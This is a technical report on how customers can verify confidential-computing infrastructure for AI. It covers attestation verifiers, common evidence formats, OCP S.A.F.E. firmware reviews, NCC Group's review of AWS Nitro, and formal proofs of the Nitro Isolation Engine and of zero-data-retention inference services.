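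NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft all run services that check attestation evidence. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service checks a GPU's report in much the same way as a local verifier and returns the result as a signed token, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA. Intel Trust Authority checks a processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, then combines the results in one token. Microsoft's Azure Attestation can check machines that Microsoft itself rents out.

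NVIDIA splits its result in a way that could help a provider limit what it discloses. According to NVIDIA, an overall token contains the result for the whole request, and separate tokens contain the details for each GPU or switch. The overall token includes the separate tokens only as hashes. A provider could therefore show a customer the overall token and withhold the others, although NVIDIA presents the split as a way to organise results, not as a privacy feature. A customer who accepted only the overall token could not set its own minimum version or check which GPUs the result covered.

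The main objection to verdicts is that they require customers to trust the seller again. With NVIDIA's service, the company that made the GPU also decides whether it passes. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* nevertheless recommends this service as the option with "the highest level of security". The recommendation has some merit because customers can easily make mistakes when they write their own checks, but the service is the most secure option only for customers who already trust NVIDIA.

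The strength of the objection depends on who runs the service. A customer with an NVIDIA GPU already relies on NVIDIA's keys and reference values, so letting NVIDIA check the evidence requires fairly little extra trust. It still requires some, because an intruder or a government could make the service approve one bad machine, and the customer would have no evidence to examine afterwards. The objection is much stronger against a cloud company that judges its own servers, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, because customers use attestation largely to avoid trusting the provider. It is weaker against Intel Trust Authority when another company owns the servers, because that company cannot change Intel's verdict.

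### Checking the evidence locally

Customers can check the evidence themselves instead of relying on another party's verdict, but the vendors' tools still leave them partly dependent on the vendors. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that compares the measurements on the customer's own machine but gets the reference values and revocation results from NVIDIA. This protects the customer from a false verdict but not from a false reference value. Intel offers software that stores Intel's certificates locally, so a data centre can keep attesting without contacting Intel's services.

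Installing an independent verifier doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Trustee is an open-source program that checks attestations and releases keys, but with the configuration in NVIDIA's deployment guide, it sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* also lists a "customer-managed" option.

Local checking makes it harder for a provider to limit disclosure, because the customer has to receive the full evidence. The customer also needs software that can check evidence from every kind of chip. Trustee contains 11 components for checking different platforms, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one could compromise the results for all the others. These components process data that an attacker may have written, and some use old libraries with a history of serious flaws.

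TrustMee, the system that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built, replaces these components with what they call self-verifying evidence:

1. The machine sends its attestation together with a small checking program, or a reference to one.
2. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its computing time and its access to files and the network.
3. The program checks the attestation's signatures and extracts the measurements and settings.
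4. The verifier adds the program's hash, and the identity of whoever signed it, to the results.
5. The verifier compares everything with the customer's policy and signs the final result.

An attacker could send a program that approves everything, so the customer's policy has to list the programs or signers it accepts. The verifier must also choose the policy before it reads the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could make the verifier apply the Intel rules to its results by reporting that it had checked an Intel machine.

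The name "self-verifying" is therefore a little misleading, because the customer has to trust whoever wrote the checking program, usually the chip vendor. A mistake in an approved program could produce a false result for that vendor's machines, but it should not affect results for other vendors' machines or expose the verifier's signing key. This containment depends on the sandbox, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found two flaws in its compiler that could have let a program escape. TrustMee also shows the customer exactly which program produced the result, whereas a verification service might change its software without telling anyone.

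TrustMee was fast enough for practical use. Checking an AMD report took 3.67 times as long as with Trustee's ordinary software, but only 1.47 times as long, or less than 3 milliseconds extra, when the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox. Checks for TDX and SGX were slightly faster than Trustee's, but only because TrustMee used a more efficient library. With that library, these checks would have run about three times as fast outside the sandbox.

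Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote checking programs for AMD and Intel processors, but not for NVIDIA's GPUs. They also wrote one for the rules that control what a host's administrators may do inside a confidential virtual machine. Trustee shows the customer only a hash of those rules, while TrustMee lists the permitted commands and software, which is more useful to the customer because it discloses more.

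TrustMee does not hide anything from the verifier, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues suggest, as future work, how it could. The verifier would run inside its own TEE. The provider would attest the verifier and then send it an encrypted checking program, which would examine the evidence and release only the required result. The provider could keep its reference values secret, and the customer would not have to rely on the seller's verification service. This is the most promising answer to the conflict between privacy and trust, but the customer would still need to know that the secret program checked the right things, which is the same problem that secret source code creates.

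### A common format for evidence and results

Customers who use several kinds of hardware also have to interpret several kinds of report. The IETF has developed formats for different parts of the process:

- An **Entity Attestation Token** (EAT) is a standard container for claims about a device, such as its model or whether debugging is on.
- **CoRIM**, short for Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, is a draft format for the reference values and endorsements that a verifier needs.
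- An **EAT Attestation Result** (EAR) contains the verifier's judgement, with an overall status and ratings for different aspects of the machine.

These formats do not determine how much a provider discloses, but they can preserve a decision to disclose less. For example, IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft for AMD reports, forbids classifying a machine by its chip if the report was signed with a VLEK, a key tied to the cloud provider rather than to the chip.

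They don't make the reports uniform either. Intel and AMD processors still produce evidence in their own formats, and companies can add private claims to an EAT. NVIDIA calls its overall GPU result "x-nvidia-overall-att-result", while Alibaba Cloud calls its version "x-acs-overall-att-result". Software written for one would not recognise the other, even though both are EATs about NVIDIA GPUs.

In 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, responded to two government consultations, and it summarises its responses in *Securing the Agentic Future*. The consortium urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI", so that providers could credibly show that they are technically unable to access users' data. It told the British government that AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA should standardise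 their attestation reports, which it said would enable "a unified root of trust".

Neither government appears to have adopted these proposals so far. The closest development is a draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes one result format for a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs, which would let a customer receive results from different verifiers without writing new software for each. It applies only to Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs on Azure, and it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, so it does not yet suit a large model spread across several GPUs.

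The draft would also disclose far more than a verdict. A result would include an identifier for the physical platform, the Azure virtual machine's ID, and a list of the Intel security advisories that explain why a machine's firmware is out of date. With that list, an attacker would not need to look up the version numbers. The result could optionally include the full original evidence. Another field gives Microsoft's judgement of whether the virtual machine complies with Microsoft's rules, which is of little use unless the customer knows the rules and trusts Microsoft to apply them.

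A uniform format would make the evidence easier to use, but it would not create a single root of trust, because each vendor would still sign with its own keys. The proposed assurance levels could do more to limit disclosure. A customer could ask for a level instead of a list of firmware versions, and the provider could meet it without revealing how. But an independent body would have to examine the provider's systems before awarding the level, and customers would have to trust that body's judgement.

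## Can outside reviewers vouch for what customers may not see?

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can study material that a vendor won't publish. An expert with access to NVIDIA's firmware, for example, could find out what the unexplained register fields on a protected H100 reveal, and publish the answer without publishing the firmware. Customers would then depend on the expert's skill and honesty, and on how much NVIDIA had let the expert see.

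### One review for many buyers

Big cloud companies already commissioned reviews like this, but mostly for themselves. IOActive's *A SAFE Journey to Selling Devices to Cloud and Datacenter Providers* (2023) describes the old system from the viewpoint of a former Microsoft security chief who had joined IOActive, a company that sells reviews. Microsoft would buy a device only after its own staff and trusted contractors had produced a "clean" report on it. They had to assess thousands of devices from hundreds of vendors, and the firmware kept changing. Each vendor also had to meet every buyer's separate demands. EDACafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security* adds that buyers often commissioned only one review, at the time of purchase, and so missed any flaws that later updates introduced.

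In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data centre hardware, launched a common scheme with Microsoft and Google. The vendor of a chip, disk or network card hires one approved reviewer, and every buyer can use the result. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., sets out the process:

1. The vendor chooses a reviewer, and the two agree on what the review will cover.
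2. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, or writes one if the vendor has none. It lists what the firmware must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and where they could get in.
3. The reviewer examines the design and the source code.
4. The vendor fixes the flaws, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
5. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed confidential report and signs a short one for the public.
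6. The vendor sends the short report to OCP for publication.

Vendors have to disclose a great deal to the reviewer. Three reviewers at NCC Group, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, ask for internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to the vendor's engineers. The depth of the review depends on which of three scopes the vendor and reviewer choose:

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | A typical question |
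|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code of the device's permanent and updatable firmware | Did the vendor leave a password or a debugging tool in the finished product? |
| 2 | Scope 1, plus the boundaries between parts of the device, including TEEs, attestation and encrypted connections | Can the main system attack the TEE? |
| 3 | Scopes 1 and 2, plus resistance to physical attack | Can someone skip a security check by disturbing the power supply? |

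An AI developer that relies on a TEE should look for at least scope 2, because even an excellent scope 1 review might not test the TEE's boundary. On a device they don't name, Kondziela and colleagues found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new TEE, which would have let one exploit the other. In other recent work, they tried to bypass secure boot on a chip, also unnamed, by injecting faults, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

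### What the public can read

The short-form report identifies the vendor, the device and the exact firmware by its hash. It summarises the scope and lists each vulnerability with a brief description and a severity score. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, it leaves out the names of functions and modules, which would give outsiders clues about how the vendor organises its code.

The detailed report contains steps for reproducing each flaw, advice on fixing it and a critique of the whole design. It also records the limits of the review, such as parts the reviewer could not fully test. Customers would benefit from knowing those limits, and the reviewer could probably describe them without revealing any code. If a vendor withholds too much, the reviewer's one remedy is to refuse to issue the short report.

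A product cannot pass or fail a S.A.F.E. review. Kondziela and colleagues contrast the scheme with certifications such as Common Criteria, which test a product against a list of explicit requirements. S.A.F.E. confirms that an approved reviewer followed a common process, and a product can earn the endorsement with unfixed flaws as long as its report is public. The labels used for reviewed products obscure this. OCP lists products with published reports as "S.A.F.E. Approved", and AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) claims "compliance". A buyer has to read the list of flaws to judge what the approval means for a given product.

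The review of Caliptra shows what a customer can learn. Caliptra is an openly published root of trust that chip companies can build into their processors and accelerators. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review version 0.9 in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists the parts it examined: the permanent startup code, the program it starts, and the firmware that serves the rest of the chip. It also lists the questions Microsoft wanted answered, including whether an attacker could bypass the check on new firmware, whether someone could silently leave out a measurement, and whether a chip in debug mode could present a certificate that leads back to the vendor's genuine one.

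A customer can see from this list that the reviewers looked for the right things, since an attestation is useless if the root of trust can drop a measurement. The reviewers found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers addressed before publication. The timing mattered because nobody can patch the permanent code once it is built into a chip. But the report covers only one early version of a component, and it can't show whether a chip company later installed Caliptra correctly.

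The number 26 is hard to interpret by itself because it could reflect careless programmers or careful reviewers. An empty list would be even more ambiguous, and the Open Compute Project acknowledges that justifying the absence of a flaw takes much more work than demonstrating one. It therefore gives the most weight to the quality of sample reports when deciding whether to approve a reviewer.

Other reviews cover a mix of products. Bryankel (2023) wrote in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, that AMD was trying out a short-form report for its MI300X GPUs and that SK hynix had published one for a solid-state drive. In 2024 AMI published reports on its startup firmware for servers with AMD's Genoa processors and on its remote server management firmware. These reports are more useful to a data centre operator than to an AI developer,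 because the MI300X belongs to the family of GPUs that have no protected area of their own, and AMI's firmware is separate from the AMD processor that signs SEV-SNP reports. A developer should therefore look for a report on the exact firmware in its attestation rather than rely on the chip vendor's participation in the scheme.

### Requirements to review against

S.A.F.E. originally told reviewers where to look but did not specify which protections a device must have. OCP added a list of these in January 2026, called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). The list, set out by Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, includes several rules that matter for confidential computing:

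- A root of trust must measure everything that affects security, including the settings and whether debug mode is on.
- The device must refuse to go back to an older version of its firmware.
- The PCIe connection must be encrypted if the machine is in a third party's data centre or supports confidential computing.
- The root of trust must resist fault injection and attempts to extract secrets from side effects such as power use.

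S.O.L.I.D. also requires vendors to have a S.A.F.E. review and publish the short report. Hummel states that a product may have vulnerabilities, and leaves buyers to decide case by case whether they can accept them. So although S.O.L.I.D. specifies what vendors should build, the review is still not a simple pass or fail.

Requirements vary by device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that GPUs must meet the rules for both memory and roots of trust. One memory rule requires encryption, so an H100, which does not encrypt its memory, might not meet it, although Hummel seems to have ordinary memory modules in mind. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer has to document whether it is secure anyway.

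The article, which ends with an advertisement for Keysight's review service, seems too optimistic in promising that security will no longer be "hidden behind NDAs". IOActive checks devices against "S.A.F.E. Product Requirements", apparently the same list or its successor, and puts any gaps in the confidential report. Someone who read only the public report might not learn which requirements the device didn't meet.

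### Amazon's claim that its staff cannot get in

A review can cover a cloud service as well as a device. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs its virtual machines on the Nitro System, which combines a small hypervisor with separate cards for networking, storage and management. AWS states that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to the host, read a virtual machine's memory or access a customer's encrypted storage. Operators maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, none of which lets them access customers' data.

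AWS made this claim part of its contract in May 2023. In the current service terms, AWS (2026) promises that its staff have no technical means of reading or copying content on Nitro machines, and that it always logs their use of the administrative commands. This goes further than a promise of zero data retention, because AWS says its staff cannot look at the data, not merely that they won't. A customer could hold AWS to the contract if the claim proved false, but would first have to discover that it was false. Under the same terms, customers waive any right of physical access to the servers.

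In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group to examine its security claim about the Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023) say in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of the report, that they interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents. The documents stayed on an AWS system, the reviewers made no copies, and AWS had redacted parts of one document.

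| What NCC Group examined | What it excluded or took on trust |
|---|---|
| The design of the administrative commands | The hypervisor, and the firmware and software on the Nitro cards |
| Who may use the commands, and how AWS logs their use | The cards themselves and the security of the buildings |
| How AWS develops, approves and installs Nitro software | The general services that control AWS's virtual machines |
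| Whether the design supports AWS's claims | Whether AWS built the system according to that design |

The reviewers found no gap in AWS's design and concluded that it fully supported all seven claims they examined. They did no hands-on testing, and they wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them or confirm that the working system matched the design.

AWS announced that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". This is fair if the claims are about the design, but a customer could easily take it to mean that somebody had inspected the running machines. AWS now also says that its operators cannot reach data that customers send to a GPU or another AI accelerator, but none of the seven claims in the review mentions accelerators. The accelerator claim matters most to an AI developer, so it needs its own review.

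Some of NCC Group's reasoning depends on incentives. Redford and Kuan argue that AWS's employees have no reason to have access to customers' data, and that giving them access would harm the company's business. This is a good reason to expect AWS to maintain the restrictions in ordinary circumstances. It is weaker against a bribed engineer or a government order, and the report gives no assurance about later changes of policy, whether AWS chooses them or somebody forces them on it. (AWS has since designed part of the hypervisor to suit mathematical proof, which is a different kind of evidence.)

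### Compliance reports and assurance levels

Most cloud customers encounter outside review as a compliance report. A common type is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion of the controls' design on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year. Companies usually share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

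For a Type 2 report, unlike the Nitro review, the auditor samples evidence that the controls operated. The report might show, for example, that the company removed departing employees' access on time. But the auditor does not normally search the firmware for flaws, so a SOC 2 report complements a S.A.F.E. review but cannot replace it.

Hands-on testing can find problems that documents and interviews miss. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes extensive tests of 25 companies that rent out GPUs. At some, the testers could read other customers' data, including data on public inference services. At one, they chained several flaws to run code in another customer's environment, using two accounts of their own. They relied on flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, and on simple configuration mistakes. Before publication, either the providers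 confirmed the fixes or the testers checked them.

The testers needed only some interviews and the machines the providers gave them, not confidential documents. But a tester with a customer's access mostly learns what other customers could do. The Nitro review covered what the provider's own staff could do, which is hard to determine without inside access.

Customers need to know how much evidence lies behind a reviewer's verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. They designed the levels for audits of AI developers, but the same idea could apply to cloud companies:

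| Level | How much it establishes | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
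| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

NCC Group's reviewers read confidential documents about Nitro, but their review would still rank near the bottom of this scale because they accepted AWS's account of its own system. Their verdict may still be correct, but it would not hold if AWS had misled them. A provider could publish the level of its review without exposing anything sensitive, and customers would then be less likely to mistake a design review for a test of the machines.

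### Who pays the reviewer?

These reviews are easy to distrust because the company under review usually pays for them. In S.A.F.E., the vendor also chooses the reviewer, negotiates the scope and controls publication. IOActive tells potential clients that they may delay the public report or never publish it, and advertises "a report you're proud to publish". IOActive and NCC Group earn money from the scheme and helped write its rules.

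OCP has some protection against bad reviewers. A committee approves each reviewer and puts newcomers on probation for a year. It can also withdraw its approval, for instance if a reviewer endorses firmware that contains a built-in password. Reviewers must not be controlled by the company under review or have ties to a firm that sells vulnerabilities. They also sign their reports, so a scandal would damage their business.

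These rules discourage dishonest reports, but a vendor could still keep a terrible review secret and continue selling the device, without the public knowing that the review had taken place. S.O.L.I.D. requires vendors to publish the short report, and buyers can enforce this by refusing products without one. Microsoft has used its own bargaining power to require audits since October 2025. According to IOActive, it will not sign certain startup firmware from other companies unless they have had a S.A.F.E. audit within the past 12 months. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the industry. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

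A narrow scope is easier to deal with, because S.A.F.E. requires the vendor to publish the scope along with the report. NCC Group also disclosed what it left out of the Nitro review. Readers can then judge whether the omissions matter, though most customers will probably see only the provider's summary.

Even a thorough review becomes less useful as the product changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. S.A.F.E. requires every production version of the firmware to be assessed. For a new version, the reviewer studies the changes and their effects on the parts already reviewed. In a sales estimate, IOActive expects this to take 75–90% less code review than the first assessment. AI could reduce the work further, and OCP will require reviewers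 to use it alongside human experts from January 2027.

The newest report can also be incomplete. If a flaw will take a long time to fix, the vendor may ask the reviewer to leave it out of the report, typically for up to 90 days. This protects customers from attackers, but a report that lists no open flaws may be omitting a serious one. Reviewers can also miss flaws, and one audit missed a flaw in a protocol for connecting to attested machines.

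### Joining a review to an attestation

The firmware hash connects the reviewer's work to a particular machine. After the customer's verifier has checked the machine's attestation, it checks the reviewer's signature on the short-form report and compares the firmware hashes in the two documents. There are three main outcomes:

| The attested hash | What the customer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Matches a report with no open flaws | The machine reports the firmware that the reviewer endorsed |
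| Matches a report with a serious flaw | The firmware is the same, and the customer must decide whether the flaw matters |
| Matches no report | The firmware could be malicious, or simply too new for a published review |

Suppose a reviewer has examined version 7 of a GPU's firmware, and the vendor then releases version 8 to fix a dangerous flaw. A key server that accepts only reviewed firmware would reject the safer version. The developer could accept version 8 temporarily, on the vendor's word, until the follow-up review appears. That is usually the better choice once the flaw is public, but for a short period the vendor could introduce new code without an outside check.

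Matching the hashes can take some work because a device may report several measurements instead of one hash of the whole firmware file. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows that the company's ConnectX-7 network card reports its settings and successive stages of its firmware separately. NVIDIA publishes the expected values in CoRIM files, the draft format for reference values, and short-form reports now use CoRIM too. A common format helps software compare the values, but the reviewer must still list the same measurements that the device reports.

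The reviewer must also check that the hashed firmware was built from the source code it read, for example by building that code and comparing the hashes. The S.A.F.E. framework requires a hash but does not describe this step. If the reviewer just copied the vendor's hash, the vendor could show it clean source code and ship different firmware.

Bryankel argues that combining S.A.F.E. with attestation "removes trust in a single entity", because the reviewer is independent of both the device's manufacturer and the cloud company. This is correct about the quality of the firmware, since customers no longer have only the vendor's opinion of its own code. But they must still trust the vendor for the measurement, because a dishonest vendor could build a chip that reports the reviewed hash while running different firmware. A scope 3 review of the root of trust would make this harder to hide, but the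 reviewer would examine sample chips, not the one in the customer's rented server.

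## Can a mathematical proof replace inspection?

A reviewer who reads code carefully can still miss a flaw. Miller, who wrote one of four volunteer reviews of a private AI service, reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that all four missed the same flaw that year. Tests can miss flaws too, because they cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a program behaves correctly in every situation.

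A mathematical proof starts with a model, which describes the program and the machine in precise mathematical language. Engineers then state a property that should always hold and derive it from the model, and a computer checks every step.

Suppose the property is that no page of memory (a small block of fixed size) ever belongs to two virtual machines. Nobody could test every sequence of requests that customers might make, because a sequence can be any length. But a proof needs only two facts. First, the property holds when the server starts, because no virtual machine has any memory yet. Second, if the property holds before a request, it also holds afterwards, because the program assigns a page only if the page is free. The property therefore holds after any number of requests.

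### A small program that guards the memory

The main commercial example is the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of AWS's Nitro hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. AWS announced it in December 2025, and since June 2026 it has run on every AWS virtual machine that uses Graviton5, a processor AWS designed. NCC Group's earlier review of Nitro did not cover the hypervisor.

Proving that a hypervisor does all of its many jobs correctly would be an enormous task, so AWS moved isolation into a small separate program. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that this program sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the "stage two" translation tables. Each virtual machine has its own numbering for its memory, and the processor uses these tables to find the physical memory each number refers to. Anyone who could edit the tables could give one customer's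 machine access to another customer's data.

The rest of the hypervisor can't edit the tables. It has to send the Isolation Engine one of a short list of requests, known as hypercalls. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine also controls access to the processor's registers and to devices. A flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor might still stop a customer's machine from running, but should not reveal what is in the machine's memory.

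AWS has verified one component of Nitro and designed the others so that they matter less. This is a sensible way to make the proof manageable, but it means that Saidi slightly overstates the result in calling Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor".

AWS wrote its model and proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Amazon's article *Isabelle/HOL* explains that only a limited part of such a program can create a theorem. Engineers and automatic tools can suggest any steps, but the program rejects wrong ones. Someone who repeats the check therefore doesn't have to trust the people who wrote the proof.

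The model and proof had about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 theorem-proving conference, put the total at about 330,000. Much of this describes the Graviton5 processor, the engine's code and the desired properties. The line count therefore indicates how much work AWS did, but not how strong the guarantee is.

### What AWS proved

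**Functional correctness** means that the code does what its specification requires. The specification for each verified hypercall states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The proof shows that the code always meets this specification and rules out crashes, endless loops and memory errors such as reading past the end of a buffer.

A program can follow its specification perfectly and still leak secrets if the specification is bad. AWS therefore also proved confidentiality and integrity.

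**Confidentiality** takes the form of a property called noninterference. Let s and t be two possible states of the whole server, and write s ~ t if they look alike to a particular observer. Suppose the same permitted step turns s into s′ and t into t′. The property is:

if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′

If the observer can't tell two states apart before a step, they can't tell them apart afterwards, except through disclosures that the specification declares in advance. Since this holds for each step, it holds for any sequence of steps.

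Imagine two virtual machines on one server. Machine A holds a secret number, which is 3 in state s and 8 in state t. Machine B's memory contains the number 5 in both states, so they look alike to B. Each row below starts again from these states:

| Step | What B sees if the secret is 3 | What B sees if the secret is 8 | Does noninterference allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses its secret in a private calculation | 5 | 5 | Yes |
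| A gives up the page holding its secret; the engine wipes the page and gives it to B | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | Yes |
| The same, but the engine forgets to wipe the page | 5 and 3 | 5 and 8 | No |
| A deliberately sends its secret to B through a declared channel | 5 and 3 | 5 and 8 | Yes, as a declared disclosure |

If the engine's code contained the mistake in the third row, AWS could not have completed the proof. The comparison needs two states because one state can't show a leak. If A's secret is 3 and B finds a 3 in its memory, that could be a coincidence. It is a leak if B would have found an 8 had A's secret been 8.

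As the last row shows, the theorem could be true but provide very little protection if the specification declared too many disclosures. A customer therefore needs to see the list of declared disclosures, which AWS could probably publish without publishing the engine's code.

**Integrity** means that operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private state. In the example, nothing B does can change A's 3 into a 4.

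### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues report that it omits power management, various utility functions, the hypercalls that create and manage virtual machines, and some of the code that handles memory and instruction faults. They plan to add the management of PCI devices (add-on hardware such as GPUs) and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to virtual machines.

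The proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the verified code, including the Rust compiler and the hardware, which Saidi names. The compiler turns the engine's source code into machine instructions, so a compiler fault could introduce a flaw that is not in the code AWS verified. A Graviton5 chip could also behave differently from its mathematical description, in which case the theorem might not hold for the chip.

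Timing is another gap. If A's calculation takes longer when its secret is 8, and slows down hardware that both machines share, B could learn the secret by measuring how long its own operations take, even though B's memory never changes. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues argue in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* that ordinary processors and operating systems provide isolation too weak to stop such attacks, and that preventing them requires suitable hardware. AWS's summaries of its theorems do not mention timing, so customers can't assume that the proof rules out this kind of leak.

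A proof about one version of the code does not apply to the next. AWS intends to maintain the proofs as it adds features, but a customer would have no obvious way to tell if AWS released an urgent fix before the new proof was finished.

It is hard to say how much these gaps matter in practice, but the history of seL4 is encouraging. seL4 is a small operating system kernel that researchers verified with the same proof assistant, and its proof was also about a quarter of a million lines long when they announced it. According to Amazon's article, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts. They still test the unverified parts and some assumptions that nobody can express formally.

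### Can a customer check the proof?

Anyone who had the files could easily check the steps, since an ordinary laptop checked the quarter-million-line version in half an hour. Somebody would still have to read the model and the theorems to make sure they describe the right thing, which would take far longer. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a reader may have to audit a thousand lines of formal statements for a single cryptographic protocol, even when the computer checks all the reasoning. A reader would have to audit much more for the Isolation Engine.

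However, customers do not have the files. AWS has released AutoCorrode, the tool it built for reasoning about Rust code in Isabelle/HOL, and people at a PLDI (a programming languages conference) tutorial could work through examples from the project. Saidi says AWS plans to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties for independent inspection, but gives no date and does not say who will qualify. AWS does not appear to have released them by early December 2026. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) describes a technical whitepaper on the engine as open for public review, but a proof assistant cannot check a whitepaper.

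There are good reasons to believe that the proof exists and is sound. AWS has presented it to the experts most likely to spot a mistake, and Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is a coauthor of the work, although his involvement is not an independent check. Most customers still have to take AWS's word for the proof, but the claim is more specific than "our staff cannot read your data" and would be more embarrassing for AWS if it turned out to be false.

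Even with the files, a customer would have to know that the verified version of the Isolation Engine was running. AWS offers attestation for its virtual machines, which can show that only trusted software, drivers and startup processes are running on the customer's instance. This covers software inside the virtual machine, but the Isolation Engine runs underneath it, and AWS does not mention measuring the engine in its description of the attestation.

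AWS could fix this without making the engine's code public. It could publish the theorems and the declared disclosures, and let an outside reviewer read the full model, run the proof, build the engine and sign its hash. If the attestation then included a measurement of the engine, customers could compare it with the signed hash. AWS could also run the proof checker inside a TEE that attests to the result, as syft-restrict does when it checks hidden code in OpenMined's evaluations. Either way, customers would learn what AWS had proved and that the proof applied to the machine they were renting.

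### No proof for AI accelerators yet

As of December 2026, AWS has not said that the proof covers any instance with an AI accelerator. Its announcement concerns Graviton5, a general-purpose processor. AWS began renting out NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems on 1 December (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*), but these use NVIDIA's own Vera processors.

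The situation is less clear for Amazon's Trainium chips, because AWS could pair them with a Graviton5 host. Even with that host, an accelerator normally connects as a PCI device, and AWS has not finished the proofs for managing PCI devices. The proof would also not cover the accelerator's own firmware.

Customers could easily think the proof covers AI accelerators. Wilson says that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design", in the same presentation that advertises mathematical proof. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive giving "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to run NVIDIA GPUs on AWS. Both statements are about the wider Nitro design, not the theorem.

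An AI developer could still use the engine for a smaller task, protecting the key that unlocks its weights. A key server needs no GPU, so the developer could run one on a Graviton5 instance, where it would have the verified isolation.

### Proving that a service keeps no data

The Isolation Engine keeps others out of a virtual machine, but it doesn't restrict what the software inside does with a prompt. Kang and colleagues addressed that problem in December 2026 with a project called Confine, which tries to turn zero data retention from a policy into a theorem. It contains two systems:

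| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A service designed for verification | llama2.c, an existing program, unmodified |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters | Any weights in the layout of Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters |
| What the proof establishes | A successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the customer's encrypted channel | The program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |

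Verity proves a property close to noninterference. While a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in a cache. Suppose Alice asks about a medical record, and the service then reuses the same memory for Bob. A faulty program could read some of Alice's leftover entries while answering Bob. A proof of memory safety would not catch this fault, because the program is allowed to access that memory. Verity's proof would catch it, because Bob's answer has to be the same whatever Alice asked.

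Bastion proves less, but its proof covers software that was not written with proofs in mind. The proof does not show that the answers are correct. It applies to the compiled program, so it avoids one of the Isolation Engine's assumptions, that the compiler works properly. It also holds for any weights of the right layout, so a developer could offer this guarantee without disclosing its weights.

Attestation ties the proof to the running service, because the customer's computer sends a prompt only if the measurement matches software with a suitable proof. AWS has not yet described this kind of link for the Isolation Engine.

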